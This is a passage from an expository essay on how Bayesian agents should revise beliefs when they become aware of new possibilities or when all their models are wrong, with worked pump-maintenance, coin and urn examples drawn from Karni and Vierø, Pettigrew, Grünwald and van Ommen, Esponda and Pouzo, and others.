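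But a prior isn't enough for updating. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If she began with equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then she realises that the test strips may have been contaminated, which would have guaranteed five positive results. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

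Now suppose she had included a catch-all from the start, with prior τ. Let x be the probability of her results if the catch-all is true, and m their probability if one of the listed hypotheses is true. Her new probability for the catch-all is

τx / (τx + (1 − τ)m).

With equal priors for the two kitchens, m is 0.00016. If τ is 0.01, the answer is 0 when x is 0 and 0.98 when x is 1. She can't use the formula to work out which answer is nearer the truth, because "something else" doesn't predict any particular results. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both τ and x without definite values.

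She could set x by assuming that, under the catch-all, all 32 possible sequences of results are equally likely. Her probability for the catch-all then rises from 0.01 to 0.66, which would be a useful warning. But this is an extra assumption about explanations she hasn't thought of, and the explanation she eventually finds doesn't fit that assumption. She also can't safely wait to set x until she has a new hypothesis, because people can always invent one that fits the old data perfectly. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal of Wenmackers and Romeijn loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian will approach the truth, and develops a different version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

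The inspector can still compare the listed hypotheses, since τ and x cancel when we divide one posterior by another. A careless kitchen is still over three million times as probable as a careful one. For this reason, Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend that she normally leave the catch-all out of her calculations and treat her probabilities as conditional on the truth being on her list. They accept that this tells her what to believe only while she supposes that the list is complete. That may be enough for comparing theories, but she also has to decide whether to close the restaurant, and the risk of closing it by mistake depends partly on how likely the list is to be wrong.

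Their catch-all is also limited to a fixed set of possible test results. It contains every probability distribution over those results that the listed hypotheses leave out. If a strip turns a colour that is neither positive nor negative, the inspector has evidence to which even the catch-all assigns no probability. She could add "some other result" to the possible observations, but she would then need another likelihood that she can't work out.

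### When rough bounds are enough

An agent may not need exact values for the catch-all to choose well. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a forum post about arguments over the risks of AI, recommends reserving some probability for flaws and gaps in one's model. The amount can depend on how well the model has predicted so far. The post adds that this rarely changes what to do, because possibilities people can't conceive of give little guidance about how to act, so the best plan is usually the one their actual models support.

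This defence assumes that the unlisted possibilities affect the available acts about equally. We can test how much that matters by adding a catch-all with prior τ to the pump model. On an alarm, the listed states favour stopping the pump. Weighted by the probability of each state with an alarm, running costs 0.18 × 100 = 18 and stopping costs 0.26 × 30 = 7.8, a difference of 10.2. Suppose that under the catch-all, stopping could cost as much as D more than running, and that an alarm has probability x. Stopping is still the better choice if

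(1 − τ) × 10.2 > τ × x × D.

The agent doesn't know x, but x can't be more than 1. If D is 100, stopping is best for any τ below about 9%, so a very rough judgement of τ is enough. If D is 10,000 because stopping the pump might flood the building, τ has to be below about 0.1%, and few engineers could justify that much confidence in a model with one variable. The bounds are most useful when something outside the model limits D, such as a drain that prevents flooding whatever the fault is.

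Sometimes D is easy to limit because the details of the unlisted possibility don't matter, as with the machine whose scrap price is the same whatever replaces it. The forum post imagines someone 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. A bet on physics would lose in the same way no matter which new science overtook it.

A long record can make the bound useless even when its readings are ordinary. Before any readings, running the pump is better than stopping by 10 under the listed hypotheses. If it could be worse by up to 100 under the catch-all, the agent should run the pump whenever τ is below about 9%. Now suppose the agent sees ten readings with a single alarm, which is typical of a sound valve. Any exact sequence of ten readings is improbable under the listed hypotheses, but some unlisted hypothesis might predict this one with certainty. If the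 agent assumes only that x is at most 1, the limit on τ falls below 1%. After a hundred readings with ten alarms, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The agent can prevent this by assuming that no unlisted fault predicts the record more than ten times as well as its list does. The limit on τ is then about 3%, however many ordinary readings arrive. The assumption is reasonable for many faults, but the cracked casing violates it after seven alarms in a row.

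## Rules for revising beliefs after discovering a new possibility

Suppose a mechanic tells the maintenance agent that pump casings sometimes crack. The agent can now assign a probability to a crack, but conditioning doesn't determine how high it should be, or how much of it should be taken from "worn" and how much from "sound". Economists and philosophers have proposed rules for this step. Each rule keeps some of the agent's old beliefs fixed and lets the rest change, but they disagree about which beliefs to keep.

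### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that a discovery should leave the relative probabilities of the old states unchanged. If P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P′ its probability afterwards, then for any two old states s and t that it considered possible,

P′(s) / P′(t) = P(s) / P(t).

If the new states receive a total probability of q, every old probability shrinks by the same factor, so P′(s) = (1 − q) × P(s). The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it adds states and scales down the old ones, while conditioning removes states and scales up those that remain. Both preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the states they keep.

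After one alarm, the maintenance agent assigns probability 0.69 to wear and 0.31 to soundness, a ratio of 9 to 4. If it then assigns 0.2 to a cracked casing, wear falls to 0.55 and soundness to 0.25, which keeps the ratio at 9 to 4. Running the pump now has an expected loss of at least 55. If stopping the pump still means a loss of 30 whatever the fault, the agent should stop it.

Karni and Vierø, like Savage, derive their rule from choices. They assume the agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and add two conditions connecting its choices at the two times. The first, invariant risk preferences, is that the discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles with known odds over the old consequences. The second, awareness consistency, is that the agent's preference between two acts doesn't change if they have the same result in every new state.

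A pair of bets shows how the ratio follows. Suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Before it hears about casings, it is indifferent between a ticket that pays $4 if the valve is worn and a ticket that pays $9 if the valve is sound, because each is worth about $2.77. Once it knows about cracks, it treats both tickets as paying nothing if the casing is cracked. The tickets have the same result in the new state, so the agent must remain indifferent between them. That means

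4 × P′(worn) = 9 × P′(sound),

which is the old ratio of 9 to 4. An agent that changed the ratio would start to prefer one ticket, although the discovery had affected both in the same way. The condition is a relative of Savage's separability postulate.

Karni and Vierø also construct the states, which Savage took as given. In their framework, a state specifies one consequence for every available act, so two acts and two consequences make four conceivable states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, and probability can shift from the old states to the five new ones. Discovering a third act instead raises the number from four to eight, because each old state splits in two according to the new act's consequence. So if the maintenance agent learns that it can run the pump at half speed, the probability of wear stays at 0.69, and the agent only needs to divide that probability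 between the possible results of running slowly.

A person may also know about an act and a consequence without thinking that one could lead to the other. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the disease but did not connect it to the bowls. In Karni and Vierø's theory, discovering such a connection raises the probability of some states from zero to a positive number, which conditioning cannot do. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out states the agent once thought possible.

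The theory doesn't determine q. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't determine the prior either. This is a fair comparison, since q works like a prior and later evidence can revise it. The agent may not need a precise value. In the pump example, it should stop as long as q is below about 0.57, even if running with a cracked casing does no harm.

### When a discovery changes the old ratios

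The philosopher Anna Mahtani argued in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) that an agent who discovers a new possibility can't always preserve every ratio between its existing probabilities. In her example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and an onlooker believes that these coins always have a lion on the tails side. The onlooker therefore gives a probability of 1/2 to heads, to tails, and to the coin landing with a lion face up. Then she discovers that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should each stay at 1/2, but the probability of a lion has to fall, which changes the ratio of heads to lion.

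The maintenance agent has the same problem with the word "sound". It could mean that the valve isn't worn or that nothing is wrong with the pump, and an agent that has never thought about casings has no reason to distinguish them. Suppose casing cracks occur only in pumps with sound valves. If the agent preserves the ratio of worn valves to sound valves, the probability of wear stays at 0.69, and the crack's probability of 0.2 comes out of the remaining 0.31. If it preserves the ratio of worn valves to healthy pumps, the probability of wear falls to 0.55.

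Karni and Vierø's framework determines which of these answers applies, because it defines a state by what each act leads to. If running a pump with a cracked casing has a new consequence, the crack creates a new state and the probability of wear falls to 0.55. But then the probability that a valve is worn depends on how the agent happened to list its consequences, even though that list is not evidence about valves. Mahtani argued against a more general version of the rule, which covers every proposition the agent had considered, and doubted that any restriction on it would give the right results.

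Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson gave another counterexample in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). Someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter their best friend's house, and suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which would explain the visit and which the person hadn't considered. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of these two old possibilities should change.

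We can reproduce this with the pump. After the alarm, the agent discovers that sensors can fail, and it raises the probability of an alarm from a pump with a sound valve from 0.1 to 0.6. If a worn valve still sets off the alarm with probability 0.9, the probability of wear after an alarm becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

This is below 0.3, so running the pump is again the best act. The odds of a worn valve against a sound one have fallen from 9:4 to 3:8.

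A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the agent has described the old states badly. Of the 0.66 probability of an alarm, 0.18 comes from worn valves, 0.08 from false alarms of the kind the agent already knew about, and 0.40 from failed sensors. The ratio of worn valves to the known kind of false alarm is still 9 to 4. On this description, a failed sensor is a new state with probability 0.61 given an alarm, and the probabilities of the other two have shrunk in proportion. This makes the revision consistent with the rule, but the agent could write the description only after it had thought of failed sensors. Before that, it couldn't have known that the rule would preserve the ratio of worn valves to one kind of false alarm and not the ratio of worn valves to sound ones.

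The more common defence is that such examples mix new awareness with new evidence. Realising that a sensor might fail is one change, and concluding that failures are common enough to raise 0.1 to 0.6 is another. Reverse Bayesianism applies only to the change in awareness. The philosopher Joe Roussos also treats becoming aware of a possibility and forming beliefs about it as separate steps. This defence needs an account of how the steps fit together.

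### Extended Bayesianism

Extended Bayesianism, as Piermont calls it, is one rule for revising beliefs after discovering a new possibility. In Piermont's example, a patient learns that disease C has two variants and that he doesn't have the second. He first extends his old probabilities to cover the new distinction, without changing any of them. Then he conditions on the evidence in the usual way.

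| | A | B | C, first variant | C, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 for both together | |
| After extending | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After conditioning | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

The patient could also divide C unevenly. Depending on the split, the final probability of A can range from 1/2 to 2/3, and that of B from 1/4 to 1/3. A is always twice as probable as B, because the evidence doesn't exclude any part of either, but the probability of C can fall relative to both.

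Piermont states the same rule in terms of choices. Suppose the patient must buy separate insurance for each disease. Before the call, he is indifferent between insuring against A and against B, but would rather insure against C. After the call, he must still be indifferent between A and B, but he may now prefer either of them to C, because part of C has been ruled out. More generally, a preference between two bets may reverse only if the evidence excludes part of the event that has become less attractive. If the agent discovers nothing new, this condition is equivalent to ordinary conditioning.

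The sensor example fits this pattern if we give the agent suitable intermediate beliefs. Suppose it decides that one pump in six has an unreliable sensor, which gives an alarm 60% of the time when the valve is sound, and that the other sensors never give false alarms. The average rate of false alarms is then 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1, as before. Suppose also that both kinds of sensor detect a worn valve with probability 0.9. The discovery by itself then changes none of the agent's old probabilities. If a technician later reports that this pump has an unreliable sensor, conditioning on that report and the alarm gives 0.27, as above.

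Whether this description fits the example depends on where the figure of 0.1 came from. If engineers counted alarms from pumps that later proved to have sound valves, the count already includes any sensor failures, and the agent should keep the figure until it learns something about its own sensor. But if 0.1 was the manufacturer's figure for a working sensor, it never covered failures. The agent should then raise it on realising that sensors can fail, using what it already knows about electronics, even without new evidence. Extended Bayesianism doesn't allow this, because its first step preserves every old probability, including those that rested on an assumption the agent hadn't noticed.

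In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), Chloé de Canson defended a view close to the first step. She argued that becoming aware of a possibility always means dividing one the agent already had, if necessary a catch-all, so standard Bayesianism can accommodate it. This works well for Mahtani's coin, where Stonehenge divides tails. It is less helpful with the manufacturer's figure, because the agent needs to correct an old probability as well as divide it.

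Richard Pettigrew was more sceptical in *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?* (2024). He applied the arguments for conditioning, including those based on sure losses, to discoveries. In that setting, the arguments no longer support a single rule, and some of the rules they do support seem too weak while others seem too strong. Pettigrew concluded that rationality constrains people's response to a new possibility much less than their response to new evidence. The manufacturer's figure supports him, since two agents with the same probabilities can reasonably respond differently to the same discovery if they got those probabilities from different sources.

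### Forecasting something new without naming it

These rules apply after a discovery, but an agent can also estimate beforehand how likely one is, without knowing what it will be. Suppose a mechanic's log records 100 pump faults of 12 kinds. Someone who knows nothing about pumps could replace each fault's name with a number showing the order in which its kind first appeared, so the log might begin 1, 1, 2, 1, 3. They could then ask how likely the next entry is to be 13, a new kind of fault, even though nobody knows what that fault would be.

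Jim Pitman (1995) and Sandy Zabell (1997) studied a rule for such forecasts with two parameters, α and θ. After n draws that have produced k kinds, the probability that the next item is of a new kind is

(αk + θ) / (n + θ),

and the probability that it belongs to a known kind seen m times is

(m − α) / (n + θ).

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. Schipper explains the rule with an imaginary urn, similar to Pólya's. When θ is positive, the urn starts with one black ball of weight θ, which stands for novelty. If the agent draws a coloured ball, it puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. If it draws a black ball, it puts the ball back and adds another black ball of weight α and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. A larger θ makes novelty more likely from the start, while a larger α makes each discovery a stronger sign that others will follow.

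With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability that the next fault in the log is of a new kind is 7/101, or 6.9%. Augustus De Morgan's 1838 rule is the special case with α = 0 and θ = 1, which gives 1/101, or 1.0%, however many kinds have appeared. The biologist Warren Ewens's model also sets α to 0 but leaves θ free.

| Parameters | Chance that the next fault is new | Kinds expected in 100 faults | Kinds expected in 1,000 faults |
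|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, θ = 1 | 6.9% | 21 | 69 |
| α = 0, θ = 1 (De Morgan) | 1.0% | 5 | 7 |
| α = 0, θ = 3.4 | 3.3% | 12 | 20 |

Twelve kinds in 100 faults would be surprising under De Morgan's rule, but about what the agent should have expected if θ is raised to 3.4. For a longer log, the expected number of kinds is 20 with θ = 3.4 and 69 with α = 0.5. A record of how quickly new kinds have appeared helps the agent choose between these two versions.

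Schipper's contribution is to derive the rule from preferences, much as Savage derived probability. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and satisfies four further conditions:

1. It is indifferent between bets on patterns that contain the same numbers of repeats. For example, it values a bet that the first two draws will match and the third differ as highly as a bet that the last two will match and the first differ.
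2. It doesn't treat any pattern as impossible.
3. The value it places on a bet that a known kind comes next depends only on how often that kind has appeared and on the number of draws.
4. The value it places on a bet that a new kind comes next depends only on the number of kinds so far and on the number of draws.

An agent satisfies these conditions exactly when its beliefs follow the two-parameter rule. The agent's choices then determine the parameters, α and θ. Suppose it has made three draws, seeing one kind once and another twice, and it values money in proportion to its amount. If it would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next draw is a new kind, and up to 12.5 cents for one that pays $1 if the next draw is the kind seen once, then α is 0.5 and θ is 1.

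The rule also satisfies reverse Bayesianism. The ratio between the probabilities of two known kinds is (m₁ − α)/(m₂ − α), which doesn't change when a new kind appears. Schipper shows that the first condition alone doesn't guarantee reverse Bayesianism. A rule that Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 violates it. With one setting of Kuipers's rule, a kind seen three times is 2.33 times as probable as a kind seen once when only those two kinds are known, and 2.5 times as probable after a third kind appears. Schipper thinks people may reasonably violate reverse Bayesianism when a discovery changes how they interpret earlier events, but he sees no reason to violate it when they are only drawing items from the same source.

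The first of the four conditions produces partition exchangeability, which means that two patterns with the same numbers of repeats are equally probable, whatever order the items came in. This is reasonable if each draw takes place under the same conditions, but much less so for an ageing pump. The rule gives 6.9% whether all twelve kinds of fault had appeared by the 20th entry or most of them first appeared in the last 20, although in the second case an engineer would expect more new kinds of fault soon.

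The agent must also be able to recognise a new kind when it meets one. The maintenance agent records only alarm and silence. After 100 readings that include both signals, the rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 gives a 2% probability that the next reading will be a third signal. This is not the probability of a new fault, because the agent would record a cracked casing as another alarm.

### Putting a value on the unknown

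Schipper's agent has beliefs about whether something new will happen but not about what it will be like, which isn't enough for most decisions. Suppose an inspection costs 30 and would prevent any loss from the next fault if it is of a new kind. If the probability of a new kind is 6.9%, the inspection is worth paying for when such faults cost more than about 433 on average, but at De Morgan's 1.0% the threshold rises to about 3,000. The agent can use the log to help estimate the probability, but it still has to judge how large the loss would be.

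Karni and Vierø (2014), in a draft of a paper they published in 2017, add a residual consequence that stands for anything the agent can't describe. They derive from the agent's choices both a probability of discovering unknown consequences, which may not exist, and a utility for them.

In another paper called *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) illustrate this framework with a pharmaceutical company choosing between two research programmes. The company can imagine each programme either producing a treatment for a certain condition or failing, which makes four states. The theory adds "something else" as a third consequence. Later the company realises that either programme might produce a treatment for a different condition. That result becomes a describable consequence, and "something else" covers whatever remains. The four original states keep their relative probabilities.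 The probability of "something else" may go down, because there is less left to discover, or up, because the company has learned that its list was incomplete.

Suppose one programme has a 0.5 chance of a treatment worth 100, a 0.4 chance of a failure worth 0, and a 0.1 chance of "something else", a result the company can't describe. The known results contribute 50 to the programme's expected utility. If the company is indifferent between this programme and a guaranteed 53, it gives "something else" a utility of 30. If it is indifferent between the programme and a guaranteed 47, that utility is −30.

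Assigning a value to "something else" lets the company maximise expected utility again. The value reflects whether the company hopes for the unknown or fears it, but not whether that attitude is justified. Two companies with the same evidence could choose 30 and −30, and both would satisfy the theory. The meaning of "something else" also changes after each discovery, so a value that suited the old list may not suit the new one. An agent with records of how much earlier surprises cost would do better to start from those, as an insurer would.

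### How people revise their estimates

Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two experiments. In the first, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched twenty draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, though nobody told them the numbers. Each token was worth five euro cents. The students estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers, and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn with 15 balls, each worth 15 tokens in some groups and 375 in others, and emptied it into the first urn. Afterward, the students gave new estimates and a new price.

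The experimenters also varied how much warning they gave. They told some students that the original urn contained exactly two prizes, which was true at the time, and the new balls didn't affect these students' payment for the first set of answers. They warned the other students that balls with new prizes might be added to the urn, and for them the new balls did affect that payment. Letting the new balls affect that payment without warning would have come close to deceiving the students.

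Adding the balls lowers the true probabilities of the old prizes from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, so their ratio stays at 2 to 3. The students' estimates fell by an average of about 0.10 and 0.13 in three of the four groups, and by 0.08 and 0.11 in the fourth. The average ratio between the two estimates changed by no more than 0.04 in any group.

In the detailed results that Becker and colleagues (2023) presented at a conference, only 68 of 343 students kept their ratio exactly the same. In the group with a warning and a high new prize, 61 of 100 students moved their ratio in one direction and 29 moved it in the other, a split too uneven to attribute to chance. The movements almost cancelled out, so the average barely changed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people's departures from the rule are small on average more strongly than the claim that individuals follow it.

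The design also favours the rule. The original balls stay in the urn in the same proportions, so anyone who understands what has happened should keep the ratio constant. Mahtani would agree, as would Steele and Stefánsson, because adding balls doesn't change what the old evidence means, and their objections concern discoveries that do.

The students seldom allowed for prizes they hadn't seen. Their two estimates didn't have to add up to 1, so they could have left some probability for other prizes. But 327 of the 344 left none, including 182 of the 193 who had heard that new prizes might arrive. After the surprise, 284 still left none. Some may have assumed that their answers should add up to 1, since nobody asked them directly about unseen prizes.

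Their prices suggest that the warning did have an effect. Students who received it wanted about 137 tokens on average for a draw from the original urn, while the others wanted about 110. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, which would mean that the students assigned the unknown a favourable value in Karni and Vierø's sense. They also caution that people tend to ask higher prices for more uncertain gambles. The interpretation is hard to reconcile with the estimates, because a prize with probability zero shouldn't raise the price, however much the student would like it.

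In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick drew marbles from four virtual urns, 30 times from each, without knowing which colours were inside. After every draw they estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of "any other possible color". The ratios between their estimates for known colours again did not change significantly after a new colour appeared, once Becker and colleagues had corrected for the number of tests. Many students left their old estimates unchanged, perhaps because a button let them fill in their previous answers. The students expected new colours less as they made more draws, but about a third still expected one after the 30th draw, according to an earlier version of the paper (Becker and colleagues, 2020).

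Becker and colleagues found a bias in this experiment. When a new colour appeared, students gave that colour and the remaining unseen colours more probability in total than they had just given to all unseen colours. Psychologists call this unpacking, because people tend to judge an event as more likely when someone spells out its parts. But the increase is a mistake only if it exceeds what the new draw justifies. Under the two-parameter rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, someone who has made ten draws and seen two colours gives unseen colours 2/11, or 0.18. If the next draw is a new colour, it and the remaining unseen colours should together get 3/12, or 0.25.

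The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a case in which the new situation may completely replace the old one. Participants still kept their ratios roughly constant when the new situation contained parts of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old model and adopted a very different one. A sensible person would treat the mechanic's log the same way if someone replaced the pump with a different machine, because the old ratios would describe faults in a pump that was no longer there.

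## Bayesian learning when every model considered is wrong

An agent that sees a mechanic replace a pump with a different machine knows that its old probabilities no longer apply. Without such a sign, a Bayesian agent keeps conditioning on the hypotheses it has, even if none of them is true. Savage proved that a Bayesian almost certainly becomes nearly sure of the truth, but his proof assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. This assumption is called realizability, and a model is misspecified when the assumption fails. Jewson (2026) observes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that real models almost never describe exactly how the data arose. It therefore matters what a Bayesian learns when every hypothesis is false.

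### The closest hypothesis

Suppose an agent watches a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. It considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.6, and gives them equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. After 100 tosses with 45 heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

3⁴⁵ / 2⁵⁵ ≈ 82,000 to 1.

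The agent is now almost certain that the coin favours heads. If someone offers it even bets on heads, the agent expects to gain 20% of each stake, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In fact it loses 10% on average, because 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. After 1,000 tosses with 450 heads, the agent's odds that the coin favours heads are about 10⁴⁹ to 1, and it still loses 10% of each stake on average.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where such an agent's beliefs end up. Under certain conditions, the posterior settles within a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, on what the prior allows and on how the data really arise. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe where the posterior concentrates in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and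 a hypothesis Q, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. In words, we take the logarithm of how many times more probable the outcome is under P than under Q, and average it over outcomes as they really occur. The divergence is zero when Q matches P, and it is large when Q gives little probability to things that often happen. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

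For the coin, the divergence is

- 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.6) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.4) ≈ 0.046 for the hypothesis 0.6
- 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.8) ≈ 0.159 for the hypothesis 0.2.

The logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.6 grows on average by the difference, 0.113 per toss. Over 100 tosses that adds up to 11.3, which multiplies the odds by about 82,000. More tosses therefore make the agent more confident but no more accurate, because the hypothesis it is converging on stays as far from the truth as it was at the start. Jewson contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

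Learning has made this agent worse. Before the first toss, its probability of heads was 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. That was close to the truth, and the agent would have refused an even bet on heads.

The closest hypothesis in this sense is also not always the best one to act on. An agent certain of 0.2 would be further from the truth, but it would bet on tails and gain 10%. Whenever the true value lies between about 0.39 and 0.5, the posterior converges to 0.6 and the agent keeps making a losing bet.

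Berk also showed that several hypotheses may remain in the set and that the posterior need not settle among them. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, which are equally close to the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, so the agent will often favour one hypothesis by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1. If it keeps watching, it will alternate forever between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other.

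### When the posterior passes over the best model

The agent that considers 0.2 and 0.6 finds the hypothesis closer to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed by simulation that a Bayesian can fail to find the closest hypothesis it considers. In the paper's simplest experiment, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it picks x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to noise with an average of zero. On tails, it sets both x and y to zero. The Bayesian has to learn how y depends on x, and considers polynomial curves of increasing complexity, each with noise of the same size at every x.

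The right curve is the flat line y = 0. The simplest model contains it, has substantial prior probability, and is wrong only about the noise. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models, which predicted y badly. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the closest hypothesis need stronger conditions when the model is misspecified, and these experiments show that convergence can fail in quite simple problems.

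Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to how a Bayesian agent averages its hypotheses. An average can predict better than any of its parts, as when the coin agent's initial 0.4 was closer to the truth than either 0.2 or 0.6. In the curve problem, an average over many wavy curves can have a narrow predictive distribution near x = 0, where half the data have no noise, and a wider one elsewhere, which no single model on the list can do. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the complex models because they give the data high probability, even though the curve they produce predicts y poorly.

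Their remedy is to give the data less influence by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

new probability of H ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)^η.

A learning rate η of 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a rate of 0 means the agent never learns. With η = 0.5, the agent treats 100 independent observations roughly as it would normally treat 50. A method called SafeBayes chooses η by trying several rates on the data in order. For each rate, it scores how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior predicts each next observation, rather than how well the average of all the hypotheses does, and it picks the rate with the best score. With 100 data points, it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Choosing η by the ordinary Bayesian method left it close to 1 and didn't help.

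Grünwald and van Ommen say more study is needed to learn whether such failures occur in real data. They also found serious problems with several common alternatives, including cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting. Standard Bayes did well by its own measure, the probability it gave to each observation.

A lower learning rate can also correct overconfidence. Suppose an agent weighs a part 100 times on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 grams, but its model uses 1 gram. Its posterior for the weight will have a standard deviation of 0.1 grams, while the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 grams. The agent's 95% intervals will therefore contain the true weight only about 67% of the time. A learning rate of 1/4 gives the intervals the right width. Jewson reviews several ways of choosing the rate from data, and cautions that a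 single rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

None of this helps the coin agent, because its list contains no good hypothesis to recover. With η = 0.1, the odds would be only about 3 to 1 after 100 tosses, but they would be back at 82,000 to 1 after 1,000.

Jewson also describes a more radical change, which replaces the likelihood with whatever loss the agent cares about. The agent weights each hypothesis by its prior times e^(−w × loss), where w again controls the speed of learning. Over the 100 tosses, an agent making even-money bets relying on 0.6 would have lost 10 stakes, and one relying on 0.2 would have won 10. If w is 0.1, the odds favour 0.2 by e², or about 7 to 1, so the agent bets on tails and makes money.

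This works because the agent now scores hypotheses by how well they do on the bets it has to make. The resulting weights aren't a good guide to anything else. The agent would eventually refuse a 30-cent ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth 45 cents. The strength of its opinion also depends on w, which the loss function doesn't determine. With w = 1, the same 100 tosses would give odds of about 485 million to 1.

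### Data that the agent's own acts produce

The coin lands heads 45% of the time whatever the agent bets, but many agents affect the data they learn from. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for such agents. In it, the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and the agent gives probability only to the hypotheses whose predictions are closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the data that this strategy produces. They prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents with a wrong model settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

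One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the comment has no effect on the second. The instructor wants the second performance to be good, but loses reputation by criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one. The best policy is therefore to praise above-average performances and criticise below-average ones. But the instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean, and assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the comment plus noise.

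Suppose the instructor begins honestly. The students who receive criticism scored −0.80 on average the first time and score 0 the second time, so criticism seems to raise performance by 0.80. By the same reasoning, praise seems to lower it by 0.80. The instructor now has a reason to criticise some good performances. If a dishonest comment costs twice the performance's distance from the average, the equilibrium is as follows:

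| | Honest policy | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor criticises performances below | 0 | 0.88 |
| Share of students criticised | 50% | 81% |
| Apparent effect of criticism | +0.80 | +0.33 |
| Apparent effect of praise | −0.80 | −1.43 |

Praise seems more harmful than before because the instructor now reserves it for excellent performances, which are followed by the largest falls. At the threshold performance of 0.88, the apparent advantage of criticism equals the loss from criticising, and both are 1.76. Results from new students keep confirming these estimates. The dishonest comments achieve nothing, and the instructor loses an average of 0.26 per student by making them.

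The instructor could discover the mistake by praising and criticising at random, since both apparent effects would then be zero, even under the wrong model. But experimenting on only some students isn't enough if the instructor pools all the results. With random comments for one student in ten and honest comments for the rest, criticism would still seem to raise performance by 0.72. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that when an agent's model is misspecified, its beliefs can remain wrong and depend on its own acts even if it never stops experimenting.

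### A prior over every computable hypothesis

A Bayesian can reply that these agents' lists of models were needlessly short. If the coin agent had given equal prior weight to every bias from 0 to 1, then after 45 heads in 100 tosses its probability for the next head would be 46/102, or about 0.45. But this prior assumes that the tosses are independent, so if heads and tails alternated, the agent would miss the pattern, as the shop owner did with alternating sales. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended the list to include every process that a computer could simulate.

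Each process ν gets a prior of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple processes therefore start with much higher probabilities than complicated ones. The agent predicts with the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the data x. If the true process is μ, it is one of the terms in the sum, so

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

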